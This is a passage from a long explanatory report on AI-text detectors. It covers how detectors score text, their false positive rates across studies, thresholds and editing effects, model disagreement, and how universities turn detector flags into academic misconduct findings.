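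Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest average self-consistency possible for a set of models, given the number of models and their average error rate. Models reach this minimum when their mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that each misjudge 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the study's basic scoring systems in the test, the minimum is about 54%. The actual average was far higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

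The authors conclude that multiplicity can be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. They think this may be partly because they required more of their models than accuracy alone, which left fewer to choose from. But they studied one prison system and one simple type of model. Around 30% of the people tested, more than 500, still got a conflicting prediction from at least one model. The 78 models are only a sample of the possible ones, so a search like the one by Marx and colleagues might find conflicts for more people. Despite the high agreement between models, the basic scoring systems were still wrong about a third of the time.

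### Averaging, abstaining and human review

A developer can reduce the influence of any one model by training many and taking a majority vote, which is known as ensembling. The same works for repeated runs of a language model. If each run independently has an 80% chance of giving "human", a majority of five runs gives "human" 94% of the time but takes five times the computation.

Taking a majority vote among models does little to stabilize the verdict for someone on whom the models split almost evenly. A 51–50 vote decides the case, but a new set of 101 models might split 50–51 and reverse it. Voting also makes the verdict harder to explain, because no single set of rules produced it.

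Behzad and colleagues tested Reconcile, a method that uses disagreements between models to correct them instead of having the models vote. Suppose that, for a group of 200 loan applicants, one model predicts that 60% will default and another predicts 30%. If 35% of similar past applicants defaulted, the first model's prediction is clearly too high for this group, so Reconcile lowers it. Reconcile repeats this until the two models disagree substantially about only a small share of people. Each correction makes the corrected model more accurate, but the method needs enough cases with known outcomes. For an essay detector, that means many texts whose authorship someone has established independently.

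Another option is to give no verdict when the models disagree too much. Cooper and colleagues had their program abstain if a person's self-consistency was below 75%. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree to reach that threshold. In a census dataset, the error rate would have been close to 40% for the people without a verdict, and it was 8% for everyone else. Single models that always gave a verdict had an error rate of 17%.

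The drawback is that many people get no answer. With the same rule, the program would have abstained for almost half the people in the COMPAS data, and in the census data it abstained more often for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues could reduce abstentions by averaging groups of models first, but the error rate among people in the census data who still received a prediction then rose from 8% to 14%. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) point out in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* that if an institution abstained whenever any competing model disagreed, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity. That rate would be 44% in the COMPAS data that Marx and colleagues analyzed.

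Sending those cases to a person takes staff time, and the person may not decide them any better. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople overestimate the risk of reoffending. They also mention reports that prosecutors in Catalonia have cited high RisCanvi scores to oppose release, even after prison staff had reviewed the cases and lowered the risk level. Similarly, a teacher reviewing a disputed essay might be influenced by the original flag if it is visible.

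Singh and Castillo favor giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. In their test, this rule wrongly classed 27.8% of people who did not reoffend as reoffenders, compared with 43.0% for the basic scoring systems. It also missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0%. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, partly because most people did not reoffend. For essays, the equivalent rule would clear a student if any model did. This would protect more innocent students, but adding models might increase the number of cheats cleared and could not reduce it.

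### Drawing a line for a reason

An institution might object that every rule has to draw a line somewhere. A student who scores 59 on an exam with a pass mark of 60 has no grounds for an appeal just because she knows almost as much as someone who passed. On this view, a student flagged by a detector has no grounds either just because a slightly different score would have cleared her.

The objection defends the threshold well, because a school can explain why it chose 0.80. Perhaps a lower threshold would lead it to accuse too many innocent students, and people can dispute that explanation. But even with the threshold fixed at 0.80, the random seed can determine whether a student's essay scores 0.79 or 0.81. The developer had no reason to use seed 17 instead of seed 18, so the school can't explain that choice.

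The seed is at least impartial, since the developer chose it before seeing the student's essay and the school used the resulting model for everyone. A lottery can be a fair way to divide something scarce among people with equal claims to it, but a school doesn't need one because it can give any number of innocent verdicts.

Developers can sometimes choose among equally accurate models for a reason rather than by chance. Marx and colleagues support this if the reason is a genuine goal, such as similar accuracy for different racial groups, and not just a wish to eliminate the conflict between models. Many models may still remain, though. When they applied the racial accuracy criterion to the COMPAS models, 102 were still within one percentage point of the best on both accuracy and fairness. An institution in that position has no good reason to prefer one of the 102, but it can still decide,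 and explain, whether disagreement among them should count for or against the person.

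## How accurate and stable AI-text detectors are

In studies from 2026, AI-text detectors flagged between 0% and 100% of human-written texts. The range is wide because the studies used different detectors, thresholds, texts and definitions of AI-written text. An accused student needs results from tests of the detector that flagged her work, on texts similar to hers.

### What detectors measure

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model mostly writes words to which it gives a high probability, and other language models usually give those words a high probability too. The detector runs the text through a language model and averages the logarithms of the word probabilities. This average is the log-likelihood, and perplexity expresses it on another scale:

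perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ]

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of word i given the words before it. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. If a rarer word with a probability of 1/500 replaces the second word and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 20. These detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that AI wrote the text.

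But people also write predictable prose. "Further research is needed" has low perplexity whoever writes it. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) lists features that non-native writing often shares with AI text, including a narrower vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition. Polishing can also make text more predictable, as when an editor replaces an odd phrase with the usual one.

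Binoculars, a free detector that appears in many studies, uses two language models. It compares the text's perplexity with a measure of how poorly one model anticipates the other's predictions. This helps correct for subjects where any wording would be hard to predict.

Other detectors compare a text with altered versions of itself. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the text's likelihood drops. A language model picks words with high probabilities, so most changes to its text make it less likely. Changes to human text should make less difference, because many of the original words were not the most probable ones. Fast-DetectGPT estimates the same drop with much less computation.

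*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the context and leaves the text unchanged. Its detector computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice, once given everything before it and once given only the previous token. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.01, the full context raises the log-probability by ln(0.2/0.01), or about 3.0. If the model's own predictions imply an average gain of 2.0 at that point, the token's deviation is +1.0. The detector's score is the sum of these deviations divided by the standard deviation that the model's predictions imply, and a high score suggests that the text is AI-generated.

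Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin sell classifiers trained on large collections of texts labeled as human or AI. Pangram divides a text into segments and scores each one before labeling the whole text, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most probable category.

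Nobody chooses the signals a trained classifier relies on, so it is hard to say why it flagged a particular essay. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words and more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary. But the analysis pooled human texts with AI rewrites, so the pattern may only mean the rewrites contained more such words.

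General-purpose chatbots have recently caught up with specialized detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a single document with a fixed prompt and no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. A teacher who pastes an essay into one of the newest chatbots may therefore get a more accurate answer than this method's poor reputation suggests, although older and weaker models did much worse.

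### Tests on writing known to be human

Researchers can measure false positives most cleanly on texts written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because almost every flag on such a text is wrong. Current commercial detectors flag very few of these texts.

Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written, and it flagged none as AI-written. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Documents in the wider collection averaged 751 words and included student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but most are at universities and the test used public datasets.

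Karr and colleagues tested 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports the same result for both products on 200 human-written texts from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors.

A detector can produce no false flags in a test and still have a false positive rate above zero. For such tests, the last column of the table gives an upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were above that limit, a test of that size would produce at least one false flag more than 95% of the time.

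| Study | Detector | Human texts | False flags | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | 306 | 0 for each | 1% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 | 0 for each | 1.5% |

These limits apply only to texts like the ones tested. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) reports that Pangram's own evaluation found a false positive rate of 0.004% and a detection rate above 99%. The independent results are compatible with that false positive rate, but none of the tests is large enough to confirm it. Turnitin's detector is a separate product, so these results don't show how accurate it is.

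One weakness of testing detectors on old public texts is that the detectors may have been trained on the same texts. Developers need training material that is certainly human, so they mostly use writing from before 2022.

The evidence from private admissions essays largely avoids this problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much of a role, GPTZero flagged virtually no essays. An essay counted as flagged only if GPTZero labeled it AI-written with high confidence, so a school that acts on lower-confidence results can't assume the same error rate.

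### Why recent flags are harder to interpret

Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts published between 2023 and 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues warn that the flagged abstracts are not confirmed false positives, because nobody knows which authors used AI.

The rates differed greatly by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. Karr and colleagues treat this as a sign that the detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts. If Pangram flagged ordinary theological prose a quarter of the time, it should have flagged about 20 of them.

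Much of the increase therefore probably reflects real AI use, perhaps for polishing. People may also have started to write more like chatbots after reading so much of their output. A test on old texts would miss any false positives this causes, so schools also need recent texts of known authorship, such as essays that students wrote under supervision.

### How the threshold changes the result

The 100% at the other end of the range comes from Park and colleagues, who ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 documents from an English editing service. They tested each document before and after a professional editor revised it. Non-native speakers had written the documents, 104,752 of which dated from 2018 to 2022.

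On the older originals, Binoculars had a false positive rate of about 0.1% or less, while a detector based on log-likelihood had a rate of over 99%. A detector based on word ranks, meaning each word's position in the model's list of likely next words, flagged all of the originals.

These figures mostly reflect the thresholds. The 13 detectors produce scores on different scales, so Park and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. The log-likelihood detector gave the average human document a converted score of about 0.98, so it flagged nearly all of the human documents. Park and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds could give different rates.

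A detector's false positive rate means little without the share of AI texts it catches at the same threshold, because raising the threshold can make the false positive rate low for any detector. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. At that threshold, a log-likelihood detector caught only 21% of AI texts. Park and colleagues tested no AI texts, so a program that labeled every text human would have made no errors in their study.

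A threshold can also be too strict for a particular kind of text. Huang and colleagues took mathematical papers from before ChatGPT and had leading language models rewrite individual proofs and paragraphs. When Pangram 4 received the rewritten passages in LaTeX, the code mathematicians write papers in, its normal labels caught 36% of the proofs and 80% of the ordinary prose. The researchers then reset the threshold to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, which raised the share of proofs caught to 88%, so Pangram's score could already distinguish most AI-written proofs from human ones.

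The number of texts that score close to the threshold matters for individual verdicts. Karr and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the recent abstracts. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share that Pangram flagged only from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the share that GPTZero flagged from 10.1% to 8.6%. So only about three of the 336 abstracts had a Pangram score between 0.4 and 0.6, and about five had a GPTZero score in that range.

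Most verdicts from these two products therefore had large margins, which suggests they are stable, though a small edit could still change the score a lot.

### Edits to human texts

Most robustness tests alter AI texts to see whether they escape detection. Someone falsely accused needs to know how detectors respond to altered human texts. Shill and Nandi took texts of both kinds from two public collections, altered them in the same ways, and tested nine openly available detectors on them.

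Most small edits hardly affected the false positive rate. When the researchers added misspellings, removed articles, switched to alternative spellings or inserted extra spaces, every detector still flagged between 0% and 2% of the human texts. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms did not raise the rate either, because the substitutes tended to be less predictable, which made the texts look more human. But verdicts on individual texts can change even when the false positive rate stays steady, just as they can when accuracy does.

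Automatic paraphrasing had a larger effect. After the program DIPPER reworded the human texts, one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of them and Binoculars flagged 14%.

The worst results came from invisible characters, which take up no space on the page but change how a program splits up the text. With these inserted, the log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of human texts in one collection and all 1,440 in the other. Binoculars flagged 62% and 31%. RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged none in the first collection.

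A student might pick up a few invisible characters by copying text from a web page. The test inserted them so densely that almost no run of three characters stayed intact, so a few stray ones would probably matter much less. After a simple cleaning program deleted the inserted characters, the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate returned to 1%. A student whose file contains such characters could reasonably ask the school to remove them and run the detector again.

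This experiment also shows that altering only the AI texts can give misleading results. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen AI text scored higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Invisible characters raised the log-likelihood detector's scores for both AI and human texts. Adding them only to the AI texts therefore raised the figure from 75% to almost 100%, but when both groups contained them, it was 58%.

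Professional editing is a more realistic test, and Park and colleagues found that it changed detectors' flag rates in opposite directions. In the typical document, the characters the editor deleted and added totaled 17.5% of the original length. The share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each detector flagged changed as follows:

| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 21.9% | 8.9% |
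| RADAR (trained classifier) | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ (based on word probabilities) | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same period, such as 16.7% and 7.6% for MAGE, but the directions are the same. At least 13% of the documents in the table above got a different verdict from MAGE after editing. The editors' rules banned AI rewriting but allowed AI tools for catching grammatical mistakes. One author works for the editing company.

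Proofreading a student's essay could therefore cause one detector to flag it and another to stop flagging it. Neither study tested Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, so we can't assume that these commercial products react as strongly. For some of the detectors tested, many human documents also scored close to the 0.5 threshold, which makes reversals more common.

Desai and colleagues found encouraging stability in the newest chatbots. They took 190 documents that mentioned dates and replaced every year mentioned with 2026. For each of three leading models, this reversed at most four of the 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The test was narrow because it altered only dates, but it covered both robustness and repeatability.

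### Length, genre and language

Short texts give a detector less evidence. If a detector averages word scores that vary independently, the average over 50 words varies four times as much by chance as the average over 800 words. Tang and colleagues set their detector to a 5% false positive rate and tested it on openings of different lengths from the same documents. It caught 40% of the AI texts from the first 64 tokens and 80% from the first 256.

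The risk of a short human text being wrongly flagged depends on the detector. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words without changing the thresholds, one version of Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of human texts, but it caught 32% of AI texts, down from 72%. RADAR flagged 61% of the short human texts. A minimum length like Turnitin's is therefore a sensible precaution, and schools should be wary of running a single paragraph or short exam answer through a detector without one.

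Genre can affect a detector's accuracy. A proof or a description of a standard laboratory method can be worded in far fewer ways than an essay about a childhood memory, so human and AI versions have less room to differ. A detector can then miss more AI texts, as Pangram did with proofs, or flag more human ones.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that a free version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and education sites, but more on commercial ones. In their study of more than 5 million web pages, they therefore estimated each detector's false positive rates separately by language, type of site, text length and other factors.

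A threshold chosen for one language can also fail in another. Tang and colleagues chose a threshold on English texts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The rate rose to 6.95% on a second set of English texts and to 11.82% on Spanish ones. It was above 5% in seven of the eight languages tested.

The detector still separated Spanish AI texts from human ones fairly well. A random AI text scored higher than a random human text 89% of the time. But the human texts scored too high for the threshold chosen on English texts. A developer could correct this by choosing a threshold on Spanish texts, but the detector would then catch fewer AI texts. This was a research detector, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well commercial products work in Spanish.

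Changing the model inside a detector can raise the scores it gives to human texts. When Tang and colleagues replaced the model that computes the word probabilities with another version from the same family, the average score of English human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49, while the average for AI texts hardly changed. If a vendor made such a change and kept the old threshold, the detector would wrongly flag more human writers.

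### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they discriminate against people who write in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported false positive rates above 60% on essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. People still cite this result in disputes, although it comes from tests of 2023 detectors.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence of the same bias in GPTZero. In the years before ChatGPT, the false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or a similar exam. This is good evidence for GPTZero at a strict setting. But applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates do, so the result may not apply to a student with weaker English.

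All 135,389 edited documents were by non-native speakers, so the study has no native group for comparison and can't settle the dispute. It does show that non-native academic writing need not trigger a detector, since several detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the originals.

Detectors may also burden these students indirectly. Students who write in a second language have more reason to ask a chatbot to translate a sentence or correct their grammar, and a detector may then flag the result. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants, compared with 38.6% of domestic ones. The program banned AI, so most of these flags may well have been correct. At a school that allows AI help with language, the same flags could lead to accusations against students who had followed the rules.

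### When detectors disagree

The study of American newspapers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors gave different verdicts on 118 articles. In 108 of these cases, Pangram's verdict was "AI" and GPTZero's was "human", and in the other 10 the verdicts were reversed. Pangram staff co-wrote the study, which used an older version of Pangram.

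The results on abstracts suggest that Pangram flagged more articles than GPTZero because GPTZero missed many AI ones, not because Pangram wrongly flagged many human ones. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite the recent abstracts or write new ones from the articles. GPTZero missed 38% of the model's abstracts, while Pangram missed 14%.

A student flagged by one detector will often try others and cite a "human" verdict in her defense. If the detector that gave this verdict misses many AI texts, the verdict is only modest evidence that she wrote the essay. It is even weaker evidence because people can use software to disguise AI text.

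### Texts by a person and a machine

Many disagreements about accuracy are disagreements about what "AI-written" means. Suppose 1,000 students write their own essays and 200 of them then ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. A detector flags 60 of the corrected essays and 2 of the other 800. The false positive rate is 6.2% (62 of 1,000) if the corrected essays count as human-written, but 0.25% (2 of 800) if they count as AI-written.

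Researchers and vendors define AI text differently. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount, so the researchers did not score it on these texts. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human texts that AI has rewritten.

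Claude Fable 5.2, the best chatbot in the study, labeled as AI 81% of the texts that had human ideas and AI-edited prose. Under the study's definition, its verdicts on the other 19% were wrong, but a school that allows grammar correction might consider some of them right.

Heavier editing produces many more flags. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero had flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The prompt allowed general rewriting, so these figures overstate the risk from correcting punctuation. The research and ideas were still the authors' own, so whether the flags were errors depends on what editing the school had permitted.

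Detectors also differ in which part of the writing process their scores reflect. Tang and colleagues used unedited human and AI texts, human drafts edited by AI, and AI drafts that a person or program had made more human. They grouped the texts first by who wrote the draft and then by whose wording the final version had. For each grouping, they measured how often a random text from the AI group scored higher than one from the human group.

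| Detector | Grouped by original draft | Grouped by final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' detector | 89% | 66% |
| Binoculars | 71% | 77% |

If a student drafts an essay herself and has a chatbot reword it, the first detector is more likely to give it a low score and Binoculars a high one. They could disagree this way even when both are working normally. A school that punishes students for letting AI do their thinking would learn little from either score, because a student can also put a chatbot's ideas into her own words.

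## How a detector score becomes a sanction

A detector score has no consequences for a student until someone at her university acts on it. Usually a teacher reads the score and reports her, an academic integrity officer or a panel decides the case, and an administrator records the outcome. Information can disappear at each step, so the final record may not show how uncertain the original score was.

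### How widely schools use detectors

In a 2025 survey of American public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, 43% said they used AI detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them (Fortune, 2026). An earlier survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, found that 68% of middle and high school teachers had used one (Education Week, 2024).

Many universities got an AI detector through Turnitin, which they already used to check for plagiarism. Almost 98% of institutions using Turnitin had enabled the detector by July 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). Some have since switched it off, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how many teachers acted on the scores.

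High scores are common. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin's finding that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained more than 80% AI-written text. *Turnitin flags AI surge as students seek feedback, not fakes* (IT Brief UK, 2026) gives the company's figure for essays submitted since October 2025 as about 15%.

Punishments are much rarer than high scores. The universities in the Russell Group, an association of large British research universities, teach hundreds of thousands of undergraduates. They penalized just over 2,000 of these students for misusing AI in 2024–25, up from around 700 the year before, according to DESIblitz. These figures come from different countries, and some of the universities may not use a detector. But most high scores probably lead to no penalty, so whether a student is punished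 depends heavily on whether a teacher decides to report them.

### From upload to allegation

The student usually uploads her essay to Turnitin herself. If her university has enabled the detector, it runs automatically on every submission, including essays nobody suspects. The teacher sees a percentage and highlighted passages, but the student sees neither unless the teacher sends her a copy.

A teacher can check a plagiarism report by comparing the student's text with the source it matches. An AI report highlights passages but provides no source to compare them with. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* gives this as one reason the university did not enable the feature.

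The percentage also looks more precise than it is. Turnitin acknowledges that a document scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing, because the company accepts some misses to limit false positives. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* advises instructors that a score of 50 could mean anything from 35 to 65. For texts of only a few hundred words, Turnitin warns that the result is mostly "all or nothing", so a mixture of human and AI writing could score 100%.

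Universities can lose information when they explain the score. One version of the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* describes the percentage as the amount of text that Turnitin calculates is at least 98% likely to come from AI. Another version says that if the tool reports 40%, it is 98% confident in that figure.

These claims are different. Suppose 40 of an essay's 100 sentences each have a 98% chance of being AI-written. If those chances are independent, the probability that AI wrote all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A teacher who read the second explanation could greatly overestimate how certain the total was.

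Universities differ on what should happen next. UW-Superior suggests that a concerned instructor meet the student, show her the analysis and ask how she wrote the essay before deciding whether to file an incident report. The University of Melbourne doesn't allow staff to make an allegation based only on a score. Its page *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* lists other possible evidence, including invented references, unusual file metadata, a marked difference from the student's earlier work, or language not typical of the course.

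Invented references are strong corroboration of a flag because Turnitin's detector ignores reference lists, so the teacher learns something new from them. Unusual language is weaker corroboration because the detector has already analyzed it. A teacher who finds a flagged essay formulaic may only be noticing what caused the flag, and Melbourne warns that formulaic writing makes a false positive more likely.

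Staff also need time to find better evidence. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, published by the student newspaper Farrago, a Melbourne tutor said the university paid markers for 30 minutes per essay, while properly investigating whether AI wrote one took about two hours. If 10% of 1,000 essays had very high scores, investigating them all would take 200 hours. The tutor recalled that in early cases, markers would refer essays with scores of 20% or 30% to the academic running the course. The student union's advocacy service told Farrago that training and policy changes in 2025 had improved matters.

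### From allegation to record

Even where the rules require other evidence, a hearing may focus on the score. Farrago interviewed a Melbourne student who received an allegation four months after submitting an essay. The evidence was inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50%. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the only question was whether the student could think of a reason the writing might have been flagged as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

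It is almost impossible for an innocent student to explain why a detector flagged her work, because even Turnitin acknowledges that it may not be able to explain individual predictions in simple terms. She can offer drafts and notes instead, but then she is trying to prove her innocence rather than answering evidence against her.

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case where Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But Bergin reports that emails and other documents indicated the university regularly relied on the detector's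 report alone.

One of the accused, a paramedic student, had a detector score of 84%. He submitted dozens of pages of evidence and asked the university for more of its evidence against him. It sent him a copy of his essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

A panel can also misrecord what a student tells it. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem describes a student at an English university who spoke English as a second language and told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. Anyone who read the file later would see a confession, which looks like much stronger evidence than a detector score.

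The most information is lost when the panel finds the student "responsible", the usual term at American universities. The finding is the same whether she confessed or the panel relied on a score just above the threshold. Unless the university keeps the report with the finding, nobody can later tell how much depended on the detector or which version produced the score. Turnitin recalculates a percentage only if someone resubmits the document. After an August 2025 update, for example, staff had to resubmit essays to check them with the new detection features, according to the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025).

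An allegation can do harm even if the university later drops it. Bergin interviewed Madeleine, a nursing student whom ACU took six months to clear. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. A finding can also stay on a student's record after the course ends. Tan and Cheong note in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* that in the Adelphi case, a court had to order the university to remove the finding from the student's record.

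A record matters more if the same student is flagged again. With a false positive rate of 1% per essay, an honest student who submits 40 essays during her degree has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. On the same assumption, the chance that two particular essays are both falsely flagged is 1 in 10,000, so a panel might consider a second flag almost conclusive.

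A detector's errors on one student's work may not be independent, because the same writing style can trigger it repeatedly. An autistic student in Britain received a zero after a panel ruled that they had used AI, according to Library Learning Space. The university cleared the student when it reconsidered the case. Aformeziem reports that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had also concluded the student wrote without AI. If a university punishes repeat offenders more severely, a single flaw in a detector could lead to both the first penalty and the harsher second one.

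### Why some universities have dropped detectors

Several universities have stopped using Turnitin's detector because they don't trust it. ACU (2025) told staff that its pilot without the detector began on 17 March 2025. The University of Waterloo in Canada followed in September. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* lists unreliability, bias against students whose first language is not English, and cost as the reasons. In Waterloo's own tests, the detector more than once gave human writing a score of 100%.

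The University of Cape Town stopped using the score on 1 October 2025, citing false positives, false negatives and the risk to students' trust, according to Cape Times (2025). The Citizen's *UFS scraps AI detection tools in major academic integrity shift* reports that the University of the Free State, also in South Africa, dropped AI detection from July 2026 over concerns about accuracy and consistency.

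Waterloo also claimed that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. That now looks too strong, given how well Pangram and the newest chatbots did in the 2026 tests. But those tests did not cover Turnitin's detector, and a university can reasonably reject a product that failed the university's own trials.

Other universities gave reasons that would hold even if detectors improved. Curtin University in Australia disabled Turnitin's detector on 1 January 2026 to promote "trust and clarity", according to its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025). It no longer uses any AI detector when assessing students' work (*GenAI use at Curtin*).

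The University of New England, also in Australia, switched the detector off on 18 February 2026 because new rules had made it unnecessary. UNE says students may use AI freely in some tasks and complete the others under controlled conditions. This avoids most disputes about authorship, but supervised assessment takes staff time and cannot easily replace a long essay.

The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin. It argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free detectors, that Turnitin has a large archive of student writing to train on, and that the university's own procedures limit the damage from false positives. The University at Buffalo also kept the detector after a student petition against it. It told the ABA Journal (*AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*) that instructors must have additional evidence to meet its standard of proof, preponderance of the evidence,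 which means that misconduct is more likely than not.

A university that leaves Turnitin may still use AI detection. City Colleges of Chicago left in 2025 over the company's terms for student data and switched to Copyleaks, a rival that includes optional AI detection, according to the colleges' *Use of TurnItIn Ends Soon. New Platform Forthcoming*.

### Whether reviewers correct for unstable scores

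Universities that keep using detectors rely on people to catch the detectors' mistakes. If reviewers ignored arbitrary differences between scores, an unstable detector would do much less harm.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this at a selective American university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They used the same method to train two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different score bands on a scale from 1 to 10.

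For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. They measured algorithmic sensitivity, the change in an applicant's chance of a favorable decision when officers see the higher of the two models' scores instead of the lower. If the chance rises from 30% to 40%, for example, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The estimated sensitivity was 0.42 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Larger disagreements between the models did not produce consistently larger effects.

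This is good evidence that experienced reviewers need not follow a score mechanically. But the experiment could rule out only effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Since the university admitted about 4% of these applicants, a one-point effect would raise a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether the officers discounted small differences in scores or paid little attention to the scores.

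The officers had far more information than most misconduct panels. They read essays and recommendation letters, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough signal. Most importantly, they reviewed every applicant, whatever the score, while a misconduct panel normally sees only students someone has reported.

Suppose an essay scores so close to the threshold that one version of a detector would flag it and the next would not. If a panel finds 60% of flagged students responsible, and teachers bring successful cases against 1% of unflagged students, the choice of version changes the student's chance of being found responsible by 59 percentage points. If a more careful panel finds only 30% of flagged students responsible, the difference is still 29 points. Careful review reduces the harm from an unstable flag but can't remove it, because the flag largely determines who faces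 the panel.

In criminal courts, scores can affect outcomes even when a judge decides. Lee and colleagues recount Stevenson and Doleac's finding that in Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Judges were still lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

Discretion can also add unfairness. Kentucky introduced recommended bail decisions based on risk scores. Albright found that judges who departed from the recommendation imposed harsher conditions on Black defendants more often than on similar white defendants.

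People who monitor automated systems may show automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a computer's output. Lee and colleagues report that Sele and Chugunova (2024) found people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Adding a human monitor made people more willing to use the system but made its decisions less accurate.

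The evidence is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screening child welfare calls were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had miscalculated it, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They presumably had other information about the family that made the score look wrong. A teacher with only an essay and a percentage is much less likely to notice an error.

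The statement that "a human decided" is therefore weak evidence that the decision did not depend on the detector. Whether it makes a legal difference is a separate matter. If the detector had not flagged the essay, the teacher would probably still have reported the student if she had already found invented references. If she had noticed nothing wrong, there would have been no case for a human to decide.

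## How students have challenged findings of AI use

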